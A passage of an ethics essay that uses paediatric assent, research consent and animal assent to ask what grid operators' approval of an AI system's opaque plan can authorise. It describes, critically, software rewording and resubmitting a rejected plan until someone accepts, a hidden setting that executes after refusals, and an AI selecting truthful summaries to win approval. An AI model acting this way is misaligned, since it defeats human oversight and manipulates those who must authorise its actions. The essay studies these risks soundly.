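The grid plan would fail that test because the engineers' own plan would achieve most of the same reduction in blackout risk. By analogy with the research rule, the company could not use the benefit to justify going ahead without the operators' agreement. It would have a better case if the engineers had no plan of their own and the grid were about to fail.

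The rules also protect children whose parents cannot be relied on. A board may waive parental permission when requiring it would not reasonably protect the children, for example in a study of neglected or abused children, but the board must substitute another suitable protection. For children who are wards of the state, riskier studies that offer them no direct benefit require an advocate who acts in the child's best interests and has no other connection with the research. The grid operators lack an independent check, and whoever provided one would likewise need to have no other connection with the company that built the AI system.

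### When a child's no is binding

The US definition of assent does not mention dissent, but a child who objects has not affirmatively agreed, so she cannot be enrolled in a study that requires assent. The current version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, was adopted in 2024. It requires researchers to seek assent from anyone who cannot consent but is able to assent, in addition to the consent of a legal representative, and explicitly states that the person's dissent "should be respected". That provision makes no exception for studies that might benefit the person, so it protects a refusal in some cases where the US rules would let a board override it.

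Doctors treating a child have more freedom to override a refusal than researchers do. Spriggs attributes this to their different aims. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better. A researcher has duties to the participants but also wants to follow the protocol and finish the study, which is meant to help other people later. The risks of research are also often less well known. A doctor can justify giving a struggling four-year-old an injection against meningitis because it is for her own good, but a researcher usually can't justify taking an extra blood sample that way.

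The Academy's 1995 statement similarly holds that a child's persistent dissent may be ethically binding, most obviously in research that offers the child no direct benefit. In treatment, the Academy says, a refusal should carry "considerable weight" if the intervention is not essential to the child's welfare or can wait without substantial risk. It treats coercion as a last resort.

How much a child's refusal should weigh depends on the danger of delay, the kind of benefit and the risks of the treatment. Ines's brace may spare her an operation, but a few months' delay will probably do little harm, so her refusal deserves a good deal of weight. If she had appendicitis, her surgeon would have only hours to operate, and the danger of waiting would soon outweigh her objection. If she refused surgery on a malformed ear, her refusal might count for more than in either case, since the benefit depends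 largely on how she feels about her ear. The more a treatment might harm her, the more certain her doctors should be of its benefit before they force it on her.

The American Medical Association gives a child's refusal more weight than the Academy does. In its opinion, doctors and parents should respect the refusal except when "immediate intervention is essential to preserve life or avert serious, irreversible harm". Read strictly, that would let Ines refuse the brace, because a slowly worsening curve doesn't need immediate treatment. The Academy accepts that doctors may sometimes treat a child her age over her objection, though it warns that this may damage her relationship with her doctor and parents. The Academy's position is easier to defend here, because a curve that worsens over two years can be as irreversible as a sudden injury, and an eleven-year-old may be poorly placed to judge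 how she will feel about it at thirty. But the Association is right that people who want to override a child tend to see her treatment as urgent.

Both bodies suggest ways to proceed after a refusal. The Association advises doctors to explore the reasons for it and to consult an ethics committee if the disagreement continues. In the Academy's example, parents refuse a lumbar puncture to test their child for meningitis. The Academy says the doctor should ask their permission to start treatment on clinical judgment alone, rather than lose time arguing about the test.

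An AI system's plan for the grid resembles treatment in that it is meant to benefit the people the grid serves. But it is closer to research in other ways, because nobody has run the plan before, its risks are uncertain, and the company that built the system has an interest in seeing it used. Spriggs gives a refusal more weight for these reasons, and they suggest that an operator's refusal should ordinarily stop the plan.

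The comparison is weaker when we consider whom a refusal harms. If Ines won't join a study, she loses little, and nobody else had a claim on her body. If an operator turns down a good plan, thousands of people who took no part in the decision face a higher risk of a blackout. That is a reason to let someone review a refusal quickly, but it does not justify letting the system that proposed the plan overrule it.

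### The age at which children can decide

Deciding which children to ask, and how much weight to give their answers, requires some idea of how well children can make decisions. The Academy's 1995 statement suggested that adolescents, especially from the age of 14, may be as good as adults at making informed decisions about their health. It called the evidence limited and cited three works, including a 1982 study by the psychologists Weithorn and Campbell. The caution was justified, because one of the other two works was a chapter by the philosopher Dan Brock rather than an empirical study.

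More recent research puts the change at a younger age. Weisleder reports that Hein and colleagues (2014) adapted the MacCAT-CR for children. This interview tests research participants for the same four abilities that Appelbaum's examiners look for in patients. Hein and colleagues concluded that children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent and that children older than 11.2 years probably were. Researchers would have to judge children between those ages individually.

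Weisleder presents these as the ages at which children become competent to assent, but the title of Hein and colleagues' paper refers to competence to consent, and the interview holds children to much the same standard as adults. A child who fails it may still be able to assent. If assent required a pass, doctors would have little reason to ask the nine-year-old in the Academy's example about her blood test. But if many twelve-year-olds can meet an adult standard for joining a study, a lack of understanding cannot be the whole reason for denying them the final say.

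Adults' judgments of children's competence can also be self-serving. The law presumes that adults are competent and children are not, so a child has to show that she can decide. Weisleder cites work suggesting that researchers tend to find a child competent when she makes the choice they think best for her, and to steer her towards that choice when she doesn't. An employer could treat grid operators the same way, accepting every yes and asking whether they understood the plan only when they say no.

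Better explanations may help some children. O'Lonergan and Forster-Harwood (2011) found that a multimedia presentation that children could explore for themselves helped them understand two scanning procedures better than a standard assent form did. Massetti and colleagues gave a comic book about a study to 20 children aged 7 to 12, and most rated the text and pictures "excellent" or "very good". This is weaker evidence, because the children were rating how clear the comic seemed to them, and there is no reason to expect them to judge their own understanding better than adults do. Weisleder nevertheless considers the comic a promising way to obtain informed assent.

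### What researchers do in practice

A rule about assent doesn't ensure that people apply it consistently. *Operationalization of assent for research participation in pre-adolescent children* (Cayouette, O'Hearn and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 116 articles published up to November 2020. In 79 of them, researchers had enrolled children and described how they sought assent.

Only 28 of the 79 studies gave a minimum age. It ranged from 5 to 13, with a median of 7.5, and varied widely even within North America. Few of the researchers who set a minimum explained their choice. Only four studies took account of a child's cognitive ability, although the age limit is meant to stand in for that ability.

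The studies contain even less detail about the conversation itself. In 33 of them, the researchers did not report how they obtained assent, and only 13 described what they told the children. Among the studies that reported a method, the most common was to obtain assent in writing. This is somewhat at odds with Bartholome's distaste for forms, though research has stricter documentation requirements than ordinary care.

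Journals leave little room for details about assent, so their absence from a paper does not prove that the researchers treated children badly. Still, Cayouette and colleagues included only articles that mentioned assent in the title or abstract and described how it worked. These criteria would have excluded studies whose researchers thought less about assent, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

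Fourteen studies reported how many children agreed, with a median of 89% and rates ranging from 32% to 100%. A high rate could mean that most children were happy to help, or that they found it hard to refuse an adult. In two of the studies, the researchers left out children who had not assented, 14 of 84 in one and 2 of 32 in the other. The other twelve did not compare the children's answers with their parents', so readers cannot tell how often a child said no after a parent had said yes.

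Ordinary treatment has a further difficulty because ethicists disagree about what assent is for. *Pediatric Assent in Clinical Practice* (2024), a review of 29 articles from 2010 to 2020, found broad agreement that assent is morally valuable but much less agreement about what it means, how doctors should seek it and what justifies it. Some articles treated assent as a way to learn a child's preferences during an illness, and others as part of growing up. These aims can conflict. A surgeon who wants to know what Ines prefers should ask her now, whereas one who wants to teach her to make decisions might start with a less important decision than one about her spine. The review covers what ethicists wrote, so it cannot show what doctors do.

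Companies that deploy AI systems will probably take similar shortcuts. A job title is as easy to check as an age, so a utility can let every senior operator approve every plan without finding out which kinds of plan each one understands. It will also be tempted to report its approval rate, which, like the 89%, means little unless people could comfortably have said no.

### Asking when the answer is already settled

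The Academy sets a condition on the last of its four elements: "no one should solicit a patient's views without intending to weigh them seriously". It adds that if a child will have to be treated whatever she says, her doctors should tell her so and not deceive her.

This does not give the child a veto. Ines's surgeon can weigh her view seriously, agree to a term of wearing the brace only at night, and still override her by pressing for full-time wear if her curve gets worse. But if a nurse has already connected the chemotherapy drip and asks the girl with leukaemia whether she would like to start her medicine today, the question is a pretence. It is also dishonest, though the Academy does not use that word, because asking a question normally implies that the answer will make a difference. It would be better to tell her that she has to have the medicine and let her choose which arm to use,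 or whether to start before or after lunch. The Academy also notes that including children in the discussion can build trust even when nobody should ask for their agreement.

This rule transfers to AI systems more easily than the rest of paediatric practice because it doesn't depend on the approver's age or understanding. Suppose an operator rejects the grid plan, and the software rewords its summary and sends the plan to the next shift until someone accepts it. Or suppose a hidden setting carries out the changes after a third refusal. In both cases, the software shouldn't have asked for approval. The company may have good reasons to act without approval, for example if the grid is minutes from collapse, but it should then tell the operators that the changes are going ahead and ask only about what they can still affect, such as which of two towns loses power first.

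Nobody can inspect software's intentions, so a company would have to show in some other way that it takes refusals seriously. It could state in advance that a refusal stops the plan, name the person who will read the operator's reasons, and specify what new evidence would justify submitting the plan again. It could also check its logs, and if operators have refused plans but no refusal has ever stopped or changed one, it should remove the approval buttons.

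## Whether assent can make an action permissible

Doctors who ask for a child's assent assume that her answer makes a moral difference. Paul Baines, a paediatric intensive-care doctor, challenged this in a 2011 article called *Assent for children's participation in research is incoherent and wrong*. He argued that a child who is competent to decide can consent, which makes a weaker kind of agreement unnecessary, and that the agreement of a child who is not competent adds nothing. He also found the existing descriptions of assent inadequate and contradictory, according to *Dissent about assent in paediatric research*, a commentary on his article. If the same argument holds for the grid operators, either they understand the 40,000 changes well enough to consent, or their approval adds nothing and the company has no reason to keep the button.

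Cheah and Parker (2014), in *Consent and assent in paediatric research in low-income settings*, describe similar problems from their work on trials in Africa and Asia. They point out that if a child's refusal can overrule her parents' consent, the parents' permission was not really consent, and that if she wants to join a study and her parents refuse, her assent has no effect. One of their studies, in Bangladesh, followed up teenagers who had survived severe malaria as babies or toddlers. Local rules required the teenagers' assent as well as their parents' consent. Field workers disliked asking for assent, both because people there disapproved of children going against their parents' wishes and because the field workers thought the older teenagers should consent for themselves. Some of the girls were married and had children.

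Cheah and Parker conclude that a child should give her own consent when the decision is about as complex as those she already makes in daily life. For other children, they define assent as involving the child in the decision, and they expressly say that this does not mean getting her permission. They thereby concede a good deal to Baines, because involving someone in a decision does not make anything permissible.

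### Asking for its own sake

Sibley, Sheehan and Pollard, in *Assent is not consent*, replied that Baines's arguments were "incomplete or misguided" and defended assent as a way of engaging with a child about the research. In a longer defence, *Developing a new justification for assent* (2016), Sibley, Pollard and colleagues give up several of the usual arguments. They deny that assent respects a child's partial autonomy. In their view a choice is either autonomous or not, and the researcher should seek consent for an autonomous one. If the choice isn't autonomous and adults may overrule the child whenever they disagree with her, the adults are not respecting her decision even partially. They also reject appeals to children's rights, because a right to take part in a decision needs its own justification, and appeals to the child's best interests, because parents normally have the authority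 to judge what those are.

Sibley and colleagues give two other reasons for seeking a child's assent. The first is that children learn to make decisions by practising under adults' protection, and a researcher should help parents with this education because they are in charge of it. But that doesn't explain why a researcher may feel bound to talk to a child even when her parents would rather he didn't. Sibley and colleagues explain this with their second reason, the child's moral worth. Adults who are discussing her life should not act as if she weren't there. The value of assent therefore lies in asking her, whatever she answers.

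This is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't make a yes count as permission. It also leaves unclear how much weight a no should carry. Sibley and colleagues say that any respect owed to an incompetent child's refusal must rest on her moral worth. They can imagine cases in which adults may keep trying to persuade her, but they don't say when the adults must stop. A utility that consulted its operators courteously would meet this standard and would treat them better than one that told them nothing, but it couldn't later cite their yes as permission for the plan.

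In *Why children's research assent matters*, Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues (2026) give autonomy a larger role. Writing about children with cancer, mostly aged 7 to 14, they treat autonomy as a right that others must respect, a value that adults should actively promote, and something that depends on relationships. A trusted parent or nurse can help a child work out what she wants or pressure her into agreeing. The second and third ideas weaken Baines's argument, in which a child's competence is fixed before anyone speaks to her. A girl who can't understand a trial on the day of her diagnosis may understand it a month later, after a nurse has explained it in stages and asked her to repeat it in her own words.

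Norberg Wieslander and colleagues also reject the argument that children should be excluded from the most serious decisions because these demand the most maturity. They think a child who has relapsed or has a poor prognosis should have more say than other children. In practice, many children have no say. In one randomized trial, up to a third of school-aged children took no part in the decision to join, according to their parents.

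Their position on refusal is less settled. They hold that researchers should always respect a child's dissent, but also that overriding it may be justifiable when she refuses a study meant to preserve her cognitive function, because refusing could damage her ability to make decisions later. These claims conflict. If researchers respect her refusal in order to protect her autonomy, they will sometimes have reason to override it for the same purpose, so a rule that they must always respect dissent needs some other basis.

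### A will that settles the matter and a will that counts

When a patient in the United States is not competent, clinicians usually turn to a surrogate, who decides on the patient's behalf. Jason Wasserman and Mark Navin argue in *Capacity for Preferences* (2018) that clinicians should also take guidance from the patient's own preferences, even when a surrogate is available. Such patients can still have fairly stable wishes, which are "not devoid of moral weight" (Wasserman and Navin, quoted in Guidry-Grimes, *In the Balance*, 2018). *Capacity for Preferences and Pediatric Assent Implications for Pediatric Practice* (2019) extends the idea to children and offers it as a firmer basis for the American Academy of Pediatrics' guidance on assent.

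If they are right, Baines was wrong to think that an incompetent person's answer adds nothing. But a preference can have weight without settling the decision, and Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, explains the difference with two patients who both need a feeding tube to survive. Bob has had a stroke. He understands the operation, thinks it isn't worth the risk and refuses. Carl is confused about where he is, believes in conspiracies involving his doctor and has never been competent to make such decisions, but he insists that he doesn't want surgery. If Carl's surrogate decides against the tube because Carl is so strongly opposed to it, then neither man gets a tube, in both cases because he did not want one.

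Groll calls Bob's refusal "structurally decisive". It works like an order that only Bob can give, and it rules out considering whether the tube would be good for him. Carl's refusal is at most "substantially decisive". His surrogate has to decide what is best for him, and Carl's wishes are one consideration among others. In this case they outweighed the rest. If Carl had minded less, the surrogate could rightly have chosen the tube.

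Carl's wishes can affect what is good for him in two ways. Forced treatment may distress or injure him so badly that it does more harm than the illness, particularly if the treatment, like dialysis, needs his cooperation week after week. Groll also suggests, less confidently, that getting his own way may be good for Carl in itself, because shaping one's life can be part of living well even for someone below the threshold for competence.

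So people can disrespect someone even when they do what he wants because he wants it. Bob's doctor might weigh his refusal against the benefits of the tube and conclude that, on balance, Bob will be better off if he gets his way. Bob would avoid the operation, but the doctor would have treated his decision as evidence about his welfare when it was his to make. A utility could make the same mistake by using its operators' refusals as inputs to a formula and stopping a plan only when the total was against it. Even if the formula's result always matched the operators' choice, the utility would not have let them decide.

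Whether the utility owes the operators one depends on their authority, and the comparison with Carl does little to establish that. Carl's wishes count because the tube is meant for his good, whereas the grid plan is meant for the good of everyone who uses electricity. An operator's annoyance at being overruled is trivial compared with a regional blackout. If the operators' answers carry weight, it must be mainly because of what they know about the grid, what their job entitles them to decide and what they owe to the people they serve.

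### How an animal's assent can do the work of consent

In *Interspecies Justice*, Pepper and Healey defend a stronger claim than any of these writers. They argue that an animal's assent can make an action permissible in the same way that consent can, even though animals cannot give informed consent.

Pepper and Healey begin with rights of self-determination. If you have such a right over part of your life, your will settles the matter there, as Bob's does. They assume that an individual has the right if she has a strong enough interest in controlling that part of her life and is competent to do so. One example is Esther, a pig who spends her mornings rooting in the garden, playing with her toys and lying in the sun. They argue that it matters to Esther whether people groom her or make her play, partly because she usually knows better than they do what she enjoys, and partly because control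 over her own day is good for her in itself.

An animal can also be competent to make particular decisions. A dog choosing between the couch and a walk understands what she needs to know about both. She can't reflect critically on her preferences, but things go well or badly for her and she acts accordingly. Pepper and Healey consider this close enough to having values.

People need one another's consent before they touch, wash or move each other, and it isn't obvious how an animal could give it. Mark Rowlands thinks that a dog consents to a walk by responding eagerly to the word "walk", and withdraws her consent by sitting down when she notices the heat. Pepper and Healey disagree. They argue that consenting means intentionally waiving a right, and that the dog has no idea of permission and doesn't know she has any rights. Others have said that animals cannot consent because nobody can inform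 them, but this dog is well informed about the walk.

Pepper and Healey argue that consent requires more than responding to what the other person wants, because wanting something done is different from permitting it. Their example is a patient who fears for her life and wants an operation, but refuses it for religious reasons. Even if she hopes the doctor will overrule her, the doctor is not permitted to operate.

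For animals, Pepper and Healey therefore propose assent, which they define as wilful affirmation. An animal assents when her behaviour gives people reason to believe that she wants, prefers or chooses what is on offer. Jay, a dog, assents to a walk by picking up his ball and meeting his companion Karen at the gate. He can also assent to being brushed by putting up with it, if he knows what brushing involves and could run off. This standard is laxer than the rule for children in American research, which does not count a failure to object as assent. But Pepper and Healey ask for clearer evidence when more is at stake, so indifference may be enough for stroking an animal, though not for riding one.

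Assent makes an action permissible only if the animal gives it voluntarily and with sufficient understanding. It is voluntary only if the animal has a genuine opportunity to dissent and nobody obtains her assent by threatening violence or deprivation. People must also be justified in believing that she knows what they are asking of her. Both conditions become stricter as the stakes rise. Pepper and Healey leave open how much pressure invalidates assent. This matters because they allow that a dog may reluctantly assent to a bath to avoid being banished to the kitchen, which looks rather like a threat of deprivation.

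On this account, an animal's assent can make an action permissible even though the animal doesn't waive anything. Someone who consents releases another person from a duty. An animal's assent instead shows that she is well enough disposed to the activity that it doesn't violate her right in the first place. For example, when Karen brushes Jay with his assent, she isn't imposing anything on him.

In one example, Dan has been looking after a stray cat, Hubert, through a Canadian winter and regularly opens the door to invite him in. Hubert usually accepts, but sometimes prefers to sit in the snow. Dan must then leave him there, even though a car or a raccoon might hurt him, because Hubert knows what being outside is like and can come in whenever he chooses. Dan's belief that Hubert would be better off indoors does not justify bringing him in.

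Then a deadly virus spreads among the local street cats. A vaccine would protect Hubert with little pain and no harmful side effects, but he resists being caught. Pepper and Healey think Dan may catch him anyway, because Hubert cannot understand the virus or what the vet would do, and nobody can explain it to him. His resistance still counts, but only as Carl's does, as part of what is good for him. Resistance can sometimes be reason enough not to treat an animal. Sorensen, another cat, is terrified of the vet and needs surgery for a condition that isn't life-threatening. His companion may rightly decide against it because the distress would be worse than living with some discomfort or stiffness.

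The case of Hubert in the snow is the best answer to Baines, who assumed that anyone competent to decide can also consent. Hubert is competent to decide whether to come in, but he cannot consent to anything. Many small children may be in the same position about a hug. A two-year-old has no idea that she could waive a right, but she knows what a hug is and whether she wants one. If so, her yes would make the hug permissible, as well as giving her practice and showing her respect. Her yes would not make a trial of chemotherapy permissible, because she does not understand what that involves.

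Pepper and Healey set aside relations between humans, so applying their account to children or grid operators goes beyond what they claim. Their separate argument about whether people should have power over pets at all raises a different problem for anyone who depends on a more capable AI system.

### What the operators' yes can do

Unlike Hubert, the grid operators know what a permission is and that pressing yes is supposed to give one. But they do not understand the plan, whereas Hubert does understand the snow.

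That makes assent a poor fallback for the company when the operators' approval falls short of informed consent. On Pepper and Healey's account, assent doesn't require the concept of permission, but it does require sufficient understanding of what is going to happen, and more of it when the stakes are higher. To count the operators' approval as assent, the company would have to waive the requirement of understanding, which is the one condition the account keeps.

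Willingness also cannot replace permission among people who know the difference. An operator may like the plan and hope it goes ahead, but still refuse to approve it because the utility requires a second engineer to check it. The company must respect that refusal, just as the doctor must respect the religious patient's.

It matters why the operators don't understand. Pepper and Healey compare an animal who lacks some information to a patient whose doctor has not yet explained the procedure. The decision is still the patient's, and the doctor should tell her what she needs to know. Likewise, if the company could tell the operators what they are missing, it has a duty to do so, and their ignorance does not give it the right to decide for them.

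When no explanation could help the people in the control room, they are closer to Hubert the cat facing the vaccine. That similarity is not enough to show that the AI system may act for them as Dan acts for Hubert. Dan is justified because he knows about the virus and has good reason to trust the vaccine, and no person in the control room has that knowledge. Pepper and Healey also assume that only Hubert bears the risks of going without the vaccine, whereas most of the people at risk in the control room case are somewhere else.

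Approval given under these conditions can still authorize whatever the operators understand and have the authority to permit. For example, they might let the system try ten reversible changes at a substation they know well, because they can foresee everything that could follow and know how to undo it. That approval would not cover the other 39,990 changes.

The operators' assent can also matter as one of two agreements that the plan needs. Suppose independent engineers test the plan and the regulator permits it on the basis of those tests. The utility might still require the agreement of the operators who will have to run the grid afterwards, much as a hospital seeks a child's assent as well as her parents' permission. The operators' assent would show that they were not being forced to take part. If the regulator has examined nothing, adding the operators' assent to its permission does not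 help, because neither is based on knowledge of the plan.

If an experienced operator reads the summary and sees nothing alarming, that is also slight evidence that the plan is sound. But the operator has judged only the summary, and an AI system can write a reassuring summary of a bad plan.

### Whether a no needs less understanding than a yes

It seems easier to refuse than to permit, because only permission changes what other people may do. If a patient refuses an operation she does not understand, the surgeon still lacks her permission.

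That is true, but a patient who says nothing also leaves the surgeon without permission, so on this argument her refusal has force only where her permission was necessary. When a patient is incompetent, somebody else can usually permit the treatment for her. Spriggs notes that young children in paediatric care routinely refuse things that clinicians are justified in imposing, or even obliged to impose. Anyone who claims that a poorly informed refusal can be binding has to explain why it should hold even when someone else is ready to give permission.

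*Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions* (Navin, Brummett and Wasserman, 2021) gives the most developed explanation. It describes Mrs P, who is 77 and has dementia and kidney disease, among other illnesses. With regular dialysis, medication and feeding, she would probably live to leave the hospital. She refuses all of it, saying she wants no more procedures or tubes and just wants to go home. Her daughter consents on her behalf, so the staff sedate and restrain her. Mrs P then dislodges her feeding tube. She can't say what the catheter in her chest is for, and she is clearly incompetent by Appelbaum's test, especially since the sliding scale sets a higher standard for her because her refusal would probably kill her.

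Navin and colleagues argue that Mrs P may still be competent to refuse. If she objects to tubes so strongly that no benefit could make up for them, she needs to know only that each treatment involves a tube. They call this a burdens-based refusal. If she wants above all to go home, or to let her illness take its course, she needs to know only that the treatments would prevent it, and her refusal is goals-based. They compare her to someone who hates moving house and can sensibly turn down every home on the market without viewing any. If Mrs P's objection really is of this kind, they think her refusal should have as much authority as that of a patient who has compared all the options. In Groll's terms, she would be in Bob's position, not Carl's.

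Navin and colleagues leave open whether anyone could consent in a similar way. It would probably be harder, because whoever accepts a treatment accepts everything that comes with it. One unacceptable feature is therefore enough to justify refusing, but one attractive feature is not enough to justify accepting. A patient could still have a goal as overriding as Mrs P's, such as living until her grandchild is born, and might say she will put up with anything to reach it. But she would need to know that the treatment gives her a better chance than the alternatives do, so she would have to compare them. She would also have to mean "anything" to include harms she has never heard of. Mrs P can refuse without knowing about the alternatives or those harms.

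A refusal of this kind still requires some understanding. The staff would have to confirm that Mrs P keeps giving the same reason, that it doesn't come from a delusion or mental illness, that nobody is coercing her and that she understands, in general terms, how serious the consequences could be. Navin and colleagues doubt that a child who refuses every vaccine because she hates needles would qualify, since she probably doesn't know how going without vaccines could harm her. Even when children qualify, their parents and doctors may sometimes overrule them.

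Other objections count even when the person objecting does not understand what is proposed. *Child's objection to non-beneficial research* contrasts models based on a child's capacity with models based on her distress. If distress is what matters, a badly informed objection counts as much as a well-informed one, because a frightened child suffers whether or not her fear is reasonable. But an objection based on distress can be outweighed, and it would help the operators little, since overruling them would not usually hurt them much.

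A burdens-based refusal suits them better. An operator may not know how the 40,000 changes work together but still know, for example, that they alter the overload protection and that no engineer has been able to check the result. She can refuse on that ground without understanding the rest of the plan, whereas no single fact of that kind would justify her approval. She does need to know roughly how much refusing would raise the risk of a blackout, so a company that shows her only the one-line summary undermines her refusals as well as her approvals.

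The operator differs from Mrs P, who is refusing something that others want to do to her own body. Mrs P may treat her dislike of tubes as overriding because it is her life. The operator is deciding about other people's electricity, so a personal horror of inscrutable software would not be reason enough. Her refusal is final about her own part in the plan, so nobody may record her approval or make her press the button. Whoever has authority over the grid decides whether the plan goes ahead without her, and that person needs better grounds than the AI system's own assurance. Until that person permits it on such grounds, the plan is unauthorized and her refusal should stop it, even if her reasons are poor.

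If the software asked "Shall I hold back these changes?", an operator who pressed no would be starting the plan, and she would need to understand as much as if she had pressed yes to "Shall I make these changes?" The timing of a refusal matters more than the wording of the question. Refusing before the first change leaves the grid as the engineers know it, but stopping after 20,000 changes could leave it in a state that nobody designed, which may be more dangerous than either the old settings or the new ones. An operator would have to understand a great deal to know whether it was safe to stop there. The company could spare her that by dividing the plan into stages, each ending with the grid in a condition that engineers have tested, and asking her again after each one.

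## When the AI can influence the answer

Asking the operators again after each stage of the grid plan is worthwhile only if their answers depend on what they think of the plan. If the AI system can predict how they will respond to each phrasing of the question, it can determine their answer by choosing the phrasing.

Ramana Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, describes this as a problem for anyone who has a lot of control over someone else and wants to respect that person's wishes. The stronger party can manipulate, "even inadvertently", whatever sign of consent they rely on, such as a nod or a signature. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, ask for and do in different settings, including ones that differ only in how the babysitter behaves.

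Suppose she knows that the boy will ask for the park if his boots are by the door, and for a film if there is a blanket on the sofa. She wants him to choose, but however she arranges the room, she knows what he will ask for. If it looks like rain, she may put the boots away without thinking and believe the film was his idea.

Kumar grants that in most real cases, such as advertising and colonisation, the stronger party has its own agenda, but he thinks a hard problem remains even when the stronger party acts out of love. He counts intelligence, speed and knowledge as forms of power alongside physical force, so an AI system could have a great deal of power over the grid operators without any authority over them.

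He also thinks one round of agreement is not enough. People need room to change their minds, seek recourse and notice things they could not have anticipated when they agreed. The boy may find the film frightening after ten minutes. The operators may learn on Wednesday what Monday's changes did to a town they had not thought about. More rounds alone don't solve the problem, because the stronger party can predict the later answers too. Kumar's best guess is that people should reduce differences in power where they can and make decisions through continuing dialogue, but he says he has no complete answer.

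### Ten truthful summaries

Suppose the system can write ten true summaries of the grid plan. One mentions the lower risk of blackouts, another the money saved, another that most of the changes are tiny. Each has a 30% chance of winning the operator's approval, independently of the others. The chance that all ten would fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%. A system that can predict which summary will work could therefore get approval about 97% of the time without stating anything false, compared with 30% if it picked a summary at random.

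The model assumes that the operator sees only one summary, that the system predicts perfectly and that the ten chances are independent. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because an operator who refuses every plan that no engineer has checked will refuse all ten versions. If half the operators do this and the rest accept each summary with probability 0.6, the average acceptance rate is still 0.3, but even a system that predicts perfectly gets approval only about half the time.

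A system that cannot predict which summary a person will approve has only the original 30% chance of approval, unless it may ask again after a refusal. If it can try ten different summaries in turn, its chance rises to the same 97%. A rule that one refusal stops the plan prevents this, but it does not stop a system that can predict which summary the person will approve and shows that one first.

Selection also makes approval less informative. Suppose that half of all plans are sound and that operators have some skill, so they approve each summary of a sound plan with probability 0.5 and each summary of a bad one with probability 0.3. If the system picks summaries at random, approval raises the chance that the plan is sound from 50% to 62.5%. If it picks a summary the operator will approve, whenever one exists, approval raises that chance to only 50.7%. Refusals become rare, but a plan that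 an operator refuses even in its most appealing form is bad about 97% of the time. A utility in this position should investigate every refusal and treat its 98.5% approval rate as only weak evidence that its plans are sound.

Knowing what the system was doing would help the operators only somewhat. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) builds on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics about swaying people by choosing which information to reveal. Suppose 30 plans in every 100 are sound, and the operators approve a plan only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. With no other information, they refuse all 100. The company then adopts a test that every sound plan passes, along with three in seven of the others. Sixty plans pass, and 30 of them are sound. The operators know exactly how the test works, correctly conclude that each of these plans has an even chance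 of being sound, and approve all 60.

The closest real test of the framing model found a much smaller effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind about a political issue. At every turn, a chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points of persuasion on a 100-point scale for open-source models, but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. Using information about the individual user added less than a point. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too alike to offer much choice, which would mean they were not independent. The 97% figure therefore describes what a very good predictor could do with varied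 material, and the systems of 2025 fell far short of it.

### Influence that leaves a choice voluntary

Consent theory allows for some influence. Faden and Beauchamp ask for a substantial absence of control by others, and a patient who takes her doctor's advice can meet that condition. Healey's *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* uses the name Gate Opener Model for the usual view, on which consent is valuable because it gives people control over whether others may act. Healey finds the model inadequate, but even on that view, selected summaries threaten the operators' control, because the operators still give permission but the system determines when they will give it.

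Only some kinds of influence leave a person in control. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as offering facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence with open aims, so that it succeeds only if the listener finds the case sound after examining it. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion differs from both persuasion and manipulation because it forcibly restricts a person's options.

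Explaining has a more modest aim than persuading, because an explanation of the grid plan succeeds if the operators know which towns would lose power first, even if they then refuse the plan. Arguing that the plan is worth the outages in those towns is persuasion, which is acceptable if the operators can check the argument's premises. It is manipulation if the software shows them photographs of a hospital in the dark because frightened people approve more plans, even if the photographs are genuine.

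A truthful summary chosen because it will get the operator's approval is harder to classify. The operator may think it over carefully and find nothing wrong with it. But Millum and Bromwich held that Miguel's consent would be invalid if his doctor used what she knew to control his decision, and a system that selects summaries this way uses its predictions about the operator to control the operator's decision. One test is whether the company could show its reason for the choice on the screen. It could say without harm that it chose the clearest summary, but if it said it chose one the operator was likely to accept, most people would want to see the other nine summaries.

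Agreement can also be involuntary even when nobody has done anything wrong. Weisleder describes children's wish to please adults. This wish can lead a child to say yes without any threat or argument, and the adult may then learn little about what the child wants.

Operators probably feel little need to please software, though they may want to please the manager who bought it. They are more likely to defer because they assume the system knows better. Deferring can be reasonable when people have checked the system's past advice, but an explanation can encourage it without helping anyone judge whether the advice is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3% of the time when the AI was wrong.

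### What persuasion experiments have found

AI systems can now out-argue skilled people in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had weeks to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached.

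The advantage seems to come from making more claims. The unconstrained systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the constrained one. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and how strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate. Extra detail on an approval screen could therefore make operators more willing to approve an action without making them better at judging it.

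An approval is an action, and opinions don't always predict actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI system made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the conversations that changed attitudes most didn't reliably change behaviour most. Hackenburg and colleagues also let people donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

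Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading is a serious limitation for an election campaign, but it hardly matters for someone seeking approval, since the grid changes take effect as soon as the operator approves them.

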